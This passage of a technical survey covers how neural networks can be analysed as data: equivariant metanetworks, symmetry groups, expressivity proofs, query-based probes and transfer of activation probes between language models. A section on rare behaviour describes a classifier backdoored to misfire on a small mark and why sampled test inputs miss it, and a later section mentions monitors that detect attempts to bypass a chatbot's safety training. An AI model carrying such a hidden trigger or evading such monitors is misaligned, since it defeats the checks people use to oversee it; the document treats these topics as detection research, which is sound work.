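Swapping two inputs changes what a network computes, so a graph without labels would have too much symmetry. The probe therefore labels each node with its layer and, for inputs and outputs, its position. Hidden neurons in the same layer share a label.

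The remaining symmetries are the graph's automorphisms, which are relabellings of its nodes that preserve connections, node types and any weight sharing. Lim and colleagues prove that each automorphism of a network's computation graph corresponds to a reordering of parameters that leaves the network's function unchanged. They also prove that their probes are equivariant to all of these reorderings, so no one has to work out the symmetry group by hand.

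Residual connections show why building the symmetry in helps. They add a layer's input to its output, so neuron k before the layer and neuron k after it must be reordered together. Drawing an extra edge of fixed weight 1 between the two neurons is enough to enforce this.

Convolutional layers need more care because they reuse the same weights at many places in an image. A 2 × 2 filter has four weights but may compute 1,024 activations on a 32 × 32 grid, and a graph of every computation would repeat the weights for each activation. Lim and colleagues use one edge per weight, with parallel edges for the different positions in the filter. They treat attention layers in a similar way and label the nodes that belong to each head.

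*Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024) presents a closely related design, Neural Graphs, and tests it on perceptrons and convolutional networks, but covers transformers only in theory. In both designs, the shared functions do not depend on the size of the graph, so one trained probe can accept target networks with different numbers of layers and neurons.

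### Generating the layers automatically

An algorithm can also derive the weight sharing. Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024), in *Universal Neural Functionals*, give one that takes a list of a network's weight arrays and the permutation that acts on each index, and returns every linear equivariant layer.

The algorithm sorts indices into groups. For a map from a matrix to itself, there are two output indices, o₁ and o₂, and two input indices, i₁ and i₂. Two indices may go in the same group only if the same permutation acts on both. When rows and columns permute independently, there are four allowed groupings:

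| Grouping | Term |
|---|---|
| {o₁, i₁}, {o₂, i₂} | the entry itself |
| {o₁, i₁}, {o₂}, {i₂} | the row sum |
| {o₁}, {i₁}, {o₂, i₂} | the column sum |
| {o₁}, {o₂}, {i₁}, {i₂} | the total |

Indices in the same group must be equal, and the layer sums over any input index that is not grouped with an output index. The resulting terms are the four from the hand derivation.

Recurrent networks feed a layer's activations back into the same layer at the next time step. The same permutation therefore acts on both the rows and the columns of a recurrent weight matrix, so any grouping of the four indices is allowed. There are 15 such groupings, including one that transposes the matrix and several that treat its diagonal separately. Automation avoids the tedious and error-prone work of finding them all by hand for every pair of weight arrays.

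The algorithm assumes that every index can be reordered, including the positions inside a convolutional filter, where reordering would change the function. Position codes correct this, as they do for inputs and outputs. The layer also has separate coefficients for each pair of weight arrays, so a deeper target network needs a new probe, which the graph approach avoids.

### How much these architectures can compute

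Restricting a probe to equivariant operations might prevent it from computing something useful. Dayan and colleagues settle much of this question for multilayer perceptrons of a fixed size. They first prove that Deep Weight Space networks, both versions of Neural Functional Networks, Graph Metanetworks and Neural Graphs are equally expressive, meaning that they can approximate the same maps on any compact set of parameter settings. The proof shows how to imitate the basic layers of each design with those of another. For these perceptrons, the choice between designs therefore depends on compute, convenience and ease of training.

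Their next theorem concerns behaviour. These architectures can approximate every continuous functional invariant on any compact set of parameter settings. The proof has two steps:

1. If two target networks compute different functions, their outputs differ at some input x. A probe that runs its target network on x gives them different readings.
2. A theorem by Pacini and colleagues (2025) states that a family of equivariant networks of this kind can approximate any continuous measurement that agrees on every pair of inputs the family cannot separate. By step 1, such a pair must compute the same function, so every functional invariant agrees on it.

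These architectures guarantee the same reading for every neuron order, but the theorem does not imply that every reading is a functional invariant. For example, the sum w₁ + w₂ is an allowed reading, but it changes when we rescale a ReLU neuron. Only training can make the reading agree across the rest of the functional class, and even a probe within ε of a functional invariant can give readings up to 2ε apart for two networks that behave identically.

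### Two networks with the same reading

Some measurements that ignore neuron order are out of reach. Dayan and colleagues prove this with two target networks, each with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons and one output. All biases are 0 and all weights in the first and last matrices are 1. The networks differ only in the middle matrix:

| Row | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
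| 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

Matrix A has rank 3 and matrix B has rank 2, where rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Reordering rows and columns never changes the rank, so the two networks lie in different orbits. Some continuous permutation-invariant measurements therefore give them different values.

If we draw only the weight-1 edges between the hidden layers, the eight hidden neurons of network A form a single ring, while those of network B form two separate rings of four. Message passing still gives both networks the same reading. All neurons in a layer start with the same numbers, and each hidden neuron has two edges of weight 1 and two of weight 0 to neurons in the other hidden layer. Every neuron in a layer therefore receives the same messages in every round.

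Row and column sums don't distinguish the two matrices either. Every row and column of both matrices sums to 2, so a new entry depends only on whether the old one was 0 or 1, and each matrix contains eight 0s and eight 1s.

Both networks compute 8 ReLU(x), as they must, because the architectures can separate any two networks that compute different functions. This limitation therefore doesn't affect a probe for behaviour, but it might affect a probe for a property of the weights, such as the rank of a matrix.

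Orbit averaging does not have this limitation. Dayan and colleagues sum an ordinary function over all orderings (only 24 × 24 = 576 here) to construct a measurement that these architectures miss.

Neural Functional Transformers, an equivariant design based on attention, can also distinguish the two networks. Their attention step compares whole rows of a matrix, and each row appears twice in B but only once in A. One attention step turns the 1s into 0.73 in A and 0.88 in B, so a threshold between these values separates the networks. The equivalence theorem therefore excludes Neural Functional Transformers.

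### When biases differ

The limitation does not apply to networks in general position, where no two neurons in the same hidden layer have the same bias. On any compact set of such networks, all of these architectures, including Neural Functional Transformers, can approximate every continuous permutation-invariant measurement.

In the proof, the probe puts the weights in a canonical order internally. Its layers approximate each neuron's rank by bias, attach the ranks to the weights, and use them to sort the weights. An ordinary network can then compute any continuous function of the result. Ranks can jump where biases tie, but a compact set without ties has a positive minimum gap between biases, so the ranks never change abruptly within it. The theorem gives no bound on the probe's size, and a narrower gap presumably requires a larger probe.

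The proof also works if neurons are sorted by the overall size of their incoming weights instead of by bias, as long as this size, for instance the sum of the weights' absolute values, differs between any two neurons in a layer. Dayan and colleagues use this version to extend the result to graph-based probes for transformers, whose attention layers may have no biases to sort.

General position is a mild condition for networks stored at full precision, because two biases that vary continuously are almost never exactly equal. Storing the biases with fewer bits makes ties more likely, because many different values round to the same one. Dayan and colleagues tested this on 60,000 networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and each storing a handwritten digit. They rounded each layer's biases to 2^q evenly spaced levels, where q is the number of bits, and counted the networks that still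 had no ties.

| Precision of biases | Networks with no tied biases (%) |
|---|---|
| Full | 100 |
| 16 bits | 97.98 |
| 12 bits | 72.66 |
| 8 bits | 0.62 |

The drop resembles the birthday problem. A layer of 32 neurons has 496 pairs, so ties become common well before the number of levels falls to 32. If the biases were spread uniformly at random over the levels, about 98.5% of networks would have no ties at 16 bits, 78% at 12 bits and 2% at 8 bits. The measured rates are lower, probably because real biases cluster. The 8-bit networks still reproduced their images reasonably well, so rounding had not destroyed them.

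Ties do not necessarily make a probe fail. Two neurons with the same bias usually have different weights, which message passing can use to tell the neurons apart. When Dayan and colleagues also accepted networks whose neurons differed in one of five measures of the size of their incoming weights, about 80% qualified at 8 bits. At 6 bits and below, many still did not qualify. The pair above, in which every weight is 0 or 1, is an extreme example of how a probe can fail.

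Equivariant maps that return new weights instead of a reading are likewise universal in general position but not otherwise. Edits that make a function more complicated face a further limit, because the output network has the same size as the original. For example, a network with one input and two ReLU units can only compute functions with at most three straight pieces. Dayan and colleagues get around this by having the probe return several networks and averaging their outputs.

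### Adding scaling and sign symmetries

Networks have symmetries besides neuron order, and a probe for behaviour would ideally ignore those too. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) adds symmetries that come from the activation function. If σ(cx) = dσ(x) for some numbers c and d, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by d without changing the function the network computes. For ReLU, c can be any positive number, with d = c. For tanh and sine, c can be 1 or −1, so the only change is a flip of sign.

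In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one input and one output, we can make a probe invariant to rescaling by replacing each neuron's (w, b, a) with w|a|, b|a| and the sign of a before applying φ. The neuron (1, 0, 2) and its rescaled version (2, 0, 1) both become (2, 0, +), so any probe built on these values gives the same output for both.

Deeper networks require a more complex design because a weight between two hidden layers scales with the neurons at both ends. If we scale neuron j by cⱼ and neuron i in the next layer by cᵢ, the weight from j to i changes by the factor cᵢ/cⱼ. The numbers stored at neuron j scale with cⱼ, so multiplying them by this weight cancels cⱼ and leaves a message that scales with cᵢ, as the update at neuron i requires. ScaleGMN, designed by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, builds its message passing from functions that preserve this kind of scaling. *Symmetry-Aware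 Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) explains that the result of the final step must not depend on each neuron's multiplier or on the order of the neurons.

Backward messages, from i to j, have the wrong scale if they use the same weight as forward messages. For positive scaling, the two-way version of ScaleGMN therefore uses a different edge feature in that direction, according to *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026). Sign flips don't cause this problem because multiplying by −1 has the same effect as dividing by −1.

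Kalogeropoulos and colleagues compare this cost with that of a rival method that adds scaling to the weight-sharing approach. They argue that the rival method needs a new sharing pattern for each type of activation function, whereas ScaleGMN keeps its overall structure and changes only the functions inside it. They also prove that, under certain conditions, ScaleGMN can simulate the forward pass of any feedforward target network and the backward pass that computes gradients during training. The equivalence and universality theorems of Dayan and colleagues do not cover ScaleGMN, because it respects a different group of symmetries.

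### Attention layers

Attention has a much larger symmetry group. Each attention head multiplies its inputs by a query matrix W^Q and a key matrix W^K, and its attention scores depend only on the product W^Q(W^K)ᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W^Q with W^Q M and W^K with W^K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged, because M and M⁻¹ cancel. A second invertible matrix can act in the same way on the head's value and output matrices. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) writes the full group for h heads of width d as

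S(h) × (GL(d) × GL(d))ʰ,

where S(h) reorders the heads and GL(d) is the group of invertible d × d matrices. The paper also shows that this group is maximal.

For 12 heads of width 64, the invertible matrices have 98,304 continuous parameters. Uniform averaging is undefined here because no uniform probability distribution exists over all invertible matrices. The graph approach does not cover these symmetries either, because relabelling nodes can only reorder weights, not mix them.

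*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) derives a layer that respects this kind of symmetry and uses it in a design called Transformer-NFN. The derivation starts from a general polynomial in the weights with unknown coefficients, because a polynomial can include products such as W^Q(W^K)ᵀ, in which M cancels. It then solves for the coefficients that make transforming the weights before applying the polynomial give the same result as transforming the output afterward. This takes nearly thirty pages of the supplement, while finding the row and column sums for a perceptron requires only a handful of cases.

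## The case for testing networks on chosen inputs

A probe that reads only the outputs f(x) on chosen test inputs avoids the lengthy algebra needed to derive an equivariant layer for attention. Its readings are functional invariants, whatever symmetries the target network has.

*Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) compares the choice to one in software security, where analysts can study an unknown program by reading its code or by running it and watching what it does.

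### Learning the test inputs

In the simplest version, a second network C turns the outputs on k test inputs into a reading:

reading = C(f(p₁), …, f(p_k)).

Training adjusts C and the test inputs together. An image is a list of pixel values, so gradient descent can improve it just as it improves weights. The error is passed back through C and then through the target network, whose weights stay fixed.

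Kahana and colleagues found that test inputs learned this way were no better than random ones. For image classifiers, they replaced the learned images with synthetic ones that looked nothing like real photographs. For networks that each store a picture, where a test input is a location in the picture, they chose locations at random. In both cases they retrained only C. For classifying stored pictures of clothing, random locations gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for 128 learned ones. The learned images showed fine, noise-like patterns and had probably overfit, meaning they suited the networks used in training but not new ones.

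Their remedy, ProbeGen, computes each test input as pᵢ = G(zᵢ), where zᵢ is a learned list of 32 numbers specific to that input and G is a generator network shared by all the test inputs. G consists of linear layers with no activation functions between them. Stacked linear layers still form a linear map, so the extra layers don't let G produce a wider range of inputs, but they do change which solutions gradient descent tends to find. For images the layers are convolutional, which encourages nearby pixels to form coherent patterns. When Kahana and colleagues added activation functions to G, the probe overfitted more and did worse on new networks.

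The inputs that ProbeGen learns give some idea of what it measures. For networks that store handwritten digits, these inputs are locations near the middle of the picture. A person can recognize the digit from those locations alone, although they cover less than 20% of the pixels. When ProbeGen is trained to predict classifiers' accuracy, less accurate classifiers spread their outputs on the learned images more evenly across the labels. A predictor given only this spread, measured by entropy, ranked classifiers by accuracy nearly as well as ProbeGen. ProbeGen therefore seems to predict accuracy largely from confidence, and it might overestimate the accuracy of a classifier that is confidently wrong.

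Using the trained probe requires only queries, but training it requires the weights of the example networks because the gradients pass through them, which takes a lot of compute for large models. The inputs and outputs must also mean the same thing in every target network. ProbeGen cannot compare a classifier of dogs with a classifier of cars, or even two classifiers that list the same labels in different orders. It also cannot return a result for each weight or layer, as an equivariant map can, so it cannot be used to edit a network.

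### How many outputs determine a function

A hundred or so outputs seem like little information about a network with thousands of parameters. Sarangi and colleagues work out how many outputs are enough for analytic networks, meaning those whose output near every point equals a power series in the inputs and parameters. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or sine activations are analytic, but ReLU networks are not.

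If an analytic network has q parameters, its outputs on almost any 2q + 1 test inputs determine its function. Any two parameter settings that give the same outputs on these inputs give the same outputs on every input. Test inputs drawn at random from a continuous distribution work with probability 1.

The result resembles the fact that a polynomial of degree n is determined by its values at n + 1 points. The difference between two such polynomials has degree at most n, so it cannot have n + 1 roots unless it is zero everywhere. An analytic network is also determined by finitely many parameters, which limits how much its function can vary between the test inputs.

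The theorem needs 2q + 1 test inputs because it compares two networks, which together have 2q parameters. Among pairs of networks that compute different functions, requiring both to agree on a test input adds an equation, which typically lowers the dimension of the set of remaining pairs by one. After 2q test inputs only isolated pairs remain, and one more input rules them out. Polynomials need fewer points because the difference between two of them is another polynomial, with only n + 1 coefficients. The count of 2q + 1 is close to the best possible. For sine networks with one hidden layer, Sarangi and colleagues construct whole regions of choices of 2q − 2 test inputs that fail to distinguish some networks that compute different functions.

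These outputs are also enough to approximate any continuous functional, meaning a measurement that changes only slightly when the function changes only slightly at every input. Different functions give different lists of outputs, and if the inputs and parameters are restricted to compact sets, the map from lists back to functions is continuous. The measurement is then a continuous function of the outputs, so an ordinary multilayer perceptron can approximate it as closely as desired. The same test inputs work for every such measurement.

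Both results have practical limits. For the 1,185-parameter network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the theorem asks for 2,371 test inputs, while the ProbeGen experiments used at most 128. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. For example, the tanh network

f(x) = tanh(100x + 10) − tanh(100x − 10)

outputs about 2 at x = 0 but only about 4 × 10⁻³⁵ at x = 0.5. In theory, that tiny value distinguishes it from a network that outputs 0 everywhere. In standard double-precision arithmetic, both outputs at x = 0.5 are exactly 0.

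### A bump between the test inputs

With ReLU, the difference can be exactly zero even in theory. Three hidden neurons are enough to make a bump:

g(x) = ReLU(x − c + ε) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − ε).

This function rises in a straight line from 0 at c − ε to a peak of ε at c, falls back to 0 at c + ε, and is 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the test inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and c = 0.55. The bumps with ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.04 have different peaks, but both are 0 at all eleven inputs. Multiplying the outgoing weights by 1,000 raises the peaks to 20 and 40 without changing any of the eleven outputs. With more test inputs, a narrower bump still fits between them, so no finite set can identify every ReLU network. Analytic networks cannot contain such a bump, because an analytic function that is 0 throughout an interval is 0 everywhere.

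Universality fails for the same reason. A network's largest output on inputs between 0 and 1 is a continuous functional, but a probe that reads only those eleven outputs must return the same number for both networks. The correct values are 20 and 40, so the probe is wrong by at least 10 on at least one network.

Sarangi and colleagues replace exact identification with an approximate guarantee. They draw N test inputs at random from a chosen probability distribution. If N is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, any network of the same architecture that matches the target on all N inputs also matches it on all but a fraction ε of the distribution. For a network with q parameters and L layers of weights, N must be on the order of qL/ε times a logarithmic factor.

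The proof starts from the fact that if another network differs from the target on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the probability that the two agree on all N random inputs is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. There are infinitely many other networks to rule out, but on any finite set of inputs they can produce only finitely many patterns of agreement and disagreement with the target. The number of patterns can be bounded because, for a fixed choice of which neurons are active on each input, a ReLU network's output is a polynomial in its parameters.

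### Recording the hidden layers

Sarangi and colleagues' method, HiddenProbe, gets more information from each run by recording the hidden layers too. Each hidden neuron then has a list of N responses, one for each test input. For example, if we run the two-unit network with units (1, 0, 2) and (3, 1, −1) at x = 0 and x = 1, the first unit's list is (0, 1) and the second's is (1, 4).

Swapping the two units swaps their lists without changing their contents. HiddenProbe therefore treats each hidden layer as an unordered set of lists and summarizes the set with an attention-based network whose output does not depend on their order. A final network combines these summaries with the target network's outputs. This is simpler than processing weights because reordering a hidden layer affects only that layer's set. However, rescaling a ReLU neuron can still change the result.

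Recording the hidden layers can greatly reduce the number of test inputs needed. Suppose the activation function is analytic, is not a polynomial and never takes the same value twice, as with tanh and sigmoid. If there are more test inputs than neurons in the widest layer, counting the input layer, the recorded responses determine all the weights and biases for almost every choice of test inputs and almost every target network. HiddenProbe ignores the order of the neurons, so its responses determine the weights and biases only up to that order.

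The proof recovers the network one layer at a time. If xᵢ(pⱼ) is the list of outputs of layer i on test input pⱼ, undoing the activation function gives

σ⁻¹(xᵢ(pⱼ)) = Wᵢ xᵢ₋₁(pⱼ) + bᵢ.

The record contains both xᵢ(pⱼ) and xᵢ₋₁(pⱼ), so these are linear equations in the unknown weights and biases. A neuron with 32 incoming weights and a bias has 33 unknowns, and 33 test inputs give 33 equations. The theorem excludes networks whose equations are not independent. For instance, if two neurons in a layer are identical, the record determines only the sum of their outgoing weights.

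For the network with 1,185 parameters, 33 test inputs can therefore replace 2,371. This mostly reduces the number of runs, because the 33 runs still record 33 × 65 = 2,145 numbers, nearly as many as before.

The reduction in test inputs depends on the activation function. The theorem does not cover the sine networks that store images in the standard benchmarks, because sine takes the same value many times. A weaker theorem covers them but reduces the number of test inputs only slightly. The table gives the number of inputs that guarantees each result for this architecture.

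| Activation function | Outputs only | All layers | What the responses determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 2,371 | 33 | The function, for almost every network if all layers are recorded and for every network otherwise |
| Sine | 2,371 | 2,242 | The function, for every network |
| ReLU | About 31 million | About 9 million | The function on 99% of inputs, with 99% probability |

Fewer test inputs may be enough in practice, especially for ReLU networks. HiddenProbe uses 128 learned test inputs, and Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that learned inputs and networks of fixed size may not satisfy the theorems' conditions.

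### Identifying attention layers

For an attention layer, a test input is a sequence of token vectors, which are lists of d numbers that represent words or parts of words. Each head scores every pair of tokens using a matrix M, built from the query and key matrices, and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1 for each token. It then uses these weights to average the token vectors and multiplies the averages by a matrix W, built from the value and output matrices. The invertible matrices that complicate the weight-space approach cancel in both M and W, so they don't affect the layer's responses.

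If there is one layer with one head, d + 1 sequences are enough to recover M and W:

1. Run the layer on d sequences that each contain a single token. A token on its own has an attention weight of 1 whatever M is, so the output is that token multiplied by W. Using d independent tokens determines W.
2. Run it on one sequence made up of the zero vector and the d coordinate vectors. If W is invertible, the output reveals the attention weights, and the logarithms of their ratios give the entries of M.

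When a layer has several heads, single-token inputs determine only the sum of the heads' W matrices, so separating the heads takes more sequences. Sarangi and colleagues prove that d(2h + 1) + 1 sequences of suitable lengths identify almost every stack of attention layers with up to h heads each, if the probe records every layer's output. With 12 heads of width 64 (d = 768), that is 19,201 sequences at any depth. The theorem for final outputs alone would require about 54 million sequences for a stack of 12 layers.

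This result covers only attention layers. It omits the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer, and layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector. The networks in the theorem also have no residual connections, and every token can attend to every other, whereas in most language models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The test sequences contain arbitrary vectors, but someone querying a language model from outside can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A version of HiddenProbe works on complete transformers, using learned sequences of different lengths, but the theorem does not apply to it.

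### Rare behaviour

The bump between test inputs is an artificial example of a real problem. Suppose someone has trained an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture contains a certain small mark, and to behave normally otherwise. If 1 in 10,000 pictures contains the mark, there is a 98.7% chance that none of 128 randomly drawn pictures will contain it. We would need to draw about 46,000 pictures for a 99% chance of including at least one with the mark. If the mark never appears in the pictures we draw from, no number of random draws will include it, and the approximate guarantee for ReLU networks does not help because it covers only that same distribution.

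Learned test inputs could do better if some of the training networks react to the same mark, since gradient descent might then move a test input towards it. This would not help with a mark that affects none of the training networks.

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves that reconstructing an unknown ReLU network with a small error at every input can require an infeasible number of outputs. For networks with 15 input variables, seven layers of at most 45 neurons and no weight larger than 2, any method needs about 10¹⁶⁰ outputs to guarantee an error below 1/1,024 at every input. This holds even for methods that use previous outputs to choose each test input. Achieving a small average error is much easier, because the number of outputs needed grows only polynomially with the number of input variables.

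High-dimensional spaces have too many places to check for a bump. If we divide a 15-dimensional cube into cells a tenth as wide, there are 10¹⁵ cells, and deeper networks can produce even narrower bumps.

The theorem is about reconstructing the hardest networks in a large class on every input, which is harder than measuring one property of a network. Average accuracy, for example, is easy to estimate from a sample of labelled inputs. But whether a network ever gives a forbidden answer may depend on a few inputs that the sample is very likely to miss.

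Recording the hidden layers helps in some cases. At x = 0.6, the three neurons that make the narrow bump output 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03, while those that make the wide one output 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01. HiddenProbe can therefore tell the two networks apart, even though both final outputs are 0. But if the bump feeds into a ReLU neuron in a second hidden layer, that neuron outputs 0 on every test input, so the record would be the same whether its outgoing weight were 1 or 1,000.

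### What the weights add

The weights contain the information that these responses lack. In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, the output is a straight line between the points where neurons switch on or off. Neuron k switches at x = −bₖ/wₖ. For the bump, these points are c − ε, c and c + ε. A function made of straight pieces has its maximum at the end of a piece, so running the network at these three points and at the two ends of the interval will find the largest output. No fixed set of test inputs will find the largest output for every such network.

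A deeper network may have far too many pieces to check, so rare behaviour can be hard to find even with access to the weights. Such access does make finding it possible in principle. The universality theorem of Dayan and colleagues for equivariant architectures covers ReLU networks, so some probe in each of these families can approximate the largest output as closely as desired.

A probe that reads only a summary of the weights can lose this advantage. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, study methods for large models, where processing every weight is expensive. An existing method, ProbeX, takes the weight matrix X of a single layer and multiplies it by a few learned vectors, which form the columns of a matrix U. It then makes its prediction from the product XU. The vectors go directly into one layer, so they are not test inputs for the whole network, but they have a similar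 blind spot. If Z is a matrix with ZU = 0, then

(X + Z)U = XU,

and the method cannot distinguish X + Z from X.

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (5, 2) both give (3, 7) when multiplied by the vector u = (1, 1), so this product can't be used to distinguish them. In a layer with 768 inputs, multiplying by 128 vectors leaves at least 640 dimensions of each row undetermined.

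Heo and colleagues propose MVProbe, which adds three more views of the matrix. One multiplies the transpose Xᵀ by learned vectors to summarize the columns instead of the rows. The other two use XXᵀ and XᵀX, whose entries measure how similar the rows and columns are, respectively. In the example, XᵀXu is (24, 34) for the first matrix and (41, 17) for the second, so this view distinguishes them. The responses from XXᵀ and XᵀX can be much larger than the others, so MVProbe puts all four views on a common scale before combining them.

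For a 768 × 768 matrix, four views with 128 vectors each produce 393,216 numbers, fewer than the 589,824 weights. No continuous map into fewer dimensions can keep every matrix distinct, so some blind spots must remain. The extra views explain only part of MVProbe's improvement over ProbeX. One experiment measured how accurately probes predicted which classes of images a ResNet, a common image classifier, had learned during fine-tuning. MVProbe reached 92.2% accuracy with all four views and 90.4% with XU alone, compared with 87.2% for ProbeX with four times its usual number of vectors.

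MVProbe also depends on neuron order. Reordering the layer's inputs changes XU, and reordering its outputs shuffles the rows of XU, which MVProbe joins into one long list. Responses like XU, which Heo and colleagues describe as permutation-equivariant, are equivariant only to reorderings of the layer's outputs. The dependence on order probably did little harm in their experiments, because fine-tuned copies of the same model tend to keep its neuron order. It could matter much more for networks trained from different random starting points, which do not share an order.

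## The case for activation probes that carry over between models

Neuron order is also a problem for the activation probes that developers use to monitor language models. These probes classify one input at a time, rather than a whole network as HiddenProbe does. For instance, a probe might detect whether a message is an attempt to bypass a chatbot's safety training.

### What a linear probe's coefficients mean

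A linear probe takes the activations at one layer, a list h of d numbers, and returns the score

f(h) = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b.

To train a linear probe, researchers record the activations h for many labelled inputs and fit the weights w and bias b, usually by logistic regression, so that high scores go with one label. Linear probes are popular partly because they are too simple to solve most tasks on their own, so high accuracy suggests that h already contained the information in an accessible form.

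A neuron permutation P turns the activations h into Ph, so a coefficient may multiply a different neuron's output. Permuting the coefficients w in the same way, as in the two-unit example, always fixes this because (Pw)·(Ph) = w·h. More generally, if a reversible change of coordinates g turns h into h′ = g(h), the probe f′ = f∘g⁻¹ undoes the change before applying f, so f′(h′) = f(h) for every input.

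A family of probes is closed under a set of coordinate changes if, for every probe in the family and every change in the set, the family also contains a probe that gives the same output in the new coordinates. Closure guarantees only that this equivalent probe exists, so someone still has to find it, whereas an invariant probe works unchanged. But closure is much less restrictive. The family of all linear probes is closed under every permutation of a layer's neurons, while a linear probe that is invariant to all of them can use only the sum of the layer's activations.

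Whether a family of probes is closed depends on which changes we allow. For example, probes that each read a single neuron are closed under permutations but not under rotations. After a 45° rotation of two neurons, the old h₁ equals (h₁′ + h₂′)/√2, so a probe must read both neurons to recover it.

### Why equal outputs imply an affine map

Lee and Kondor derive the relevant changes from their thought experiment about two language models with identical outputs. Both models end in a linear readout, a matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. Let h(x) and h\*(x) be the two models' final activations on input x, each with d numbers, and let R and R\* be their readout matrices. Equal outputs mean that

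R\*h\*(x) = R h(x) for every x.

The theorem requires that the activations h(x) span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d, so that every direction affects both readouts. R\* then has a left inverse L, a matrix with LR\* = I, and multiplying both sides by L gives h\*(x) = LR h(x). The fixed matrix LR therefore converts the first model's activations into the second's. The same argument gives a matrix that converts them back, and since the h(x) span the space, the two matrices must be inverses. If the readouts have biases, the conversion can also include a shift, which makes it an affine map h\* = Gh + t with G invertible.

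Without the rank condition, the second model could store anything, even a nonlinear function of its other activations, in a direction that its readout ignores, and its outputs would stay the same.

No two separately trained language models have exactly equal outputs, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the mean squared difference between the models' output scores is at most ε², a linear map predicts h\* from h with a mean squared error of at most ε²/s², where s is the smallest factor by which R\* stretches any direction. If s is 0.1, the root-mean-square error of this prediction is at most 10ε. Both versions assume models of equal width and apply only to the final layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that earlier layers may have different symmetries.

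### Why only polynomials remain

Linear probes are closed under affine maps, because substituting Gh + t into a linear score gives another linear score. Polynomials up to any fixed degree are closed for the same reason. Lee and Kondor prove that, apart from the space containing only the zero function, these polynomial families are the only closed finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous functions. In a finite-dimensional linear space, every probe is a weighted sum of probes from a fixed, finite list.

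The main steps of the proof are easiest to follow with a single activation h:

1. Shifts are affine maps, so if f(h) is in the space, then f(h + a) is too, and so is (f(h + a) − f(h))/a. A finite-dimensional space contains its limits, so it also contains the derivative of f. (A smoothing argument shows that the derivative exists.) Repeated derivatives must eventually become weighted sums of earlier ones, which is possible only if f is built from polynomials multiplied by exponentials, sines or cosines.
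2. Stretching is an affine map too. If eʰ were in the space, so would be e²ʰ, e³ʰ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so they cannot all fit in a finite-dimensional space. Sines and cosines fail in the same way, leaving only polynomials.
3. If h² is in the space, then so are (h + 1)² − (h − 1)² = 4h and (h + 1)² + (h − 1)² − 2h² = 2. One quadratic therefore brings in every polynomial of degree 2 or less.

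With several activations, mixing the coordinates also produces the cross terms. Replacing h₁ by h₁ + h₂ in h₁², for example, introduces h₁h₂.

The theorem covers only probe families that form a linear space. Small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width are also closed under affine maps, since the first layer can absorb the change. But they don't form a linear space, because adding two of them generally requires a wider network. Polynomials are therefore the only choice under the theorem's specific definition of a simple probe.

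The XOR task shows what the degree means in practice. Lee and Kondor took two numbers a and b, each 1 or −1, embedded them in 64 dimensions by a random affine map, and asked probes whether a = b. Linear probes reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, which is chance, while quadratic probes reached 1.000. More data would not help the linear probe. Any linear score s satisfies

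s(1, 1) + s(−1, −1) = s(1, −1) + s(−1, 1),

so it cannot be positive for both equal pairs and negative for both unequal ones. The product ab separates them immediately.

For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients and a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million. Keeping only a few of the products hᵢhⱼ would reduce that number, but a change of coordinates can turn a few products into many, so the resulting probe may no longer fit the restricted form. Lee and Kondor instead multiply two learned linear scores and add a third. This probe has only about three times as many coefficients as a linear one, and it keeps the same form under every affine map.

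The task was to detect whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on a product of two features. The probes took as input the scores that simpler grammatical probes gave each word. Results are given as AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On three sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, the linear probe scored 0.73 to 0.76, the full quadratic 0.82 to 0.87, and the product form 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it probably overfit.

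### Moving a probe without new labels

To use closure in practice, we have to estimate the change of coordinates between two models, but a probe's scores depend on only part of that change. If the rows of a matrix W are the coefficients of k linear probes, adding any vector u with Wu = 0 to the activations does not change any of the k scores. Lee and Kondor call the set of such vectors the probe-invisible subspace. Treating activations that differ by an invisible vector as the same point gives the probe-visible quotient, which has at most k dimensions, however wide the model is.

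The paper proves that if the linear probes on two models can produce exactly the same set of scoring functions on inputs, then the two quotients are copies of one space. This is because the scores an input receives determine its position in either quotient, and these scores are available from both models. The full activations don't have to match, and the models can have different widths.

To transfer a monitor, the researchers:

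1. train a bank of probes on labelled activations from the source model;
2. use a singular value decomposition of W to find coordinates for the quotient;
3. run both models on the same unlabelled texts and fit a ridge regression (a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large coefficients) that predicts the source's quotient coordinates from the target's activations;
4. apply the source probes to the predicted coordinates.

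Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and aligned the models with about 21,000 distinct texts. The table shows AUROC for the five main concepts. The control replaces the trained target with a Qwen-7B network that has random weights.

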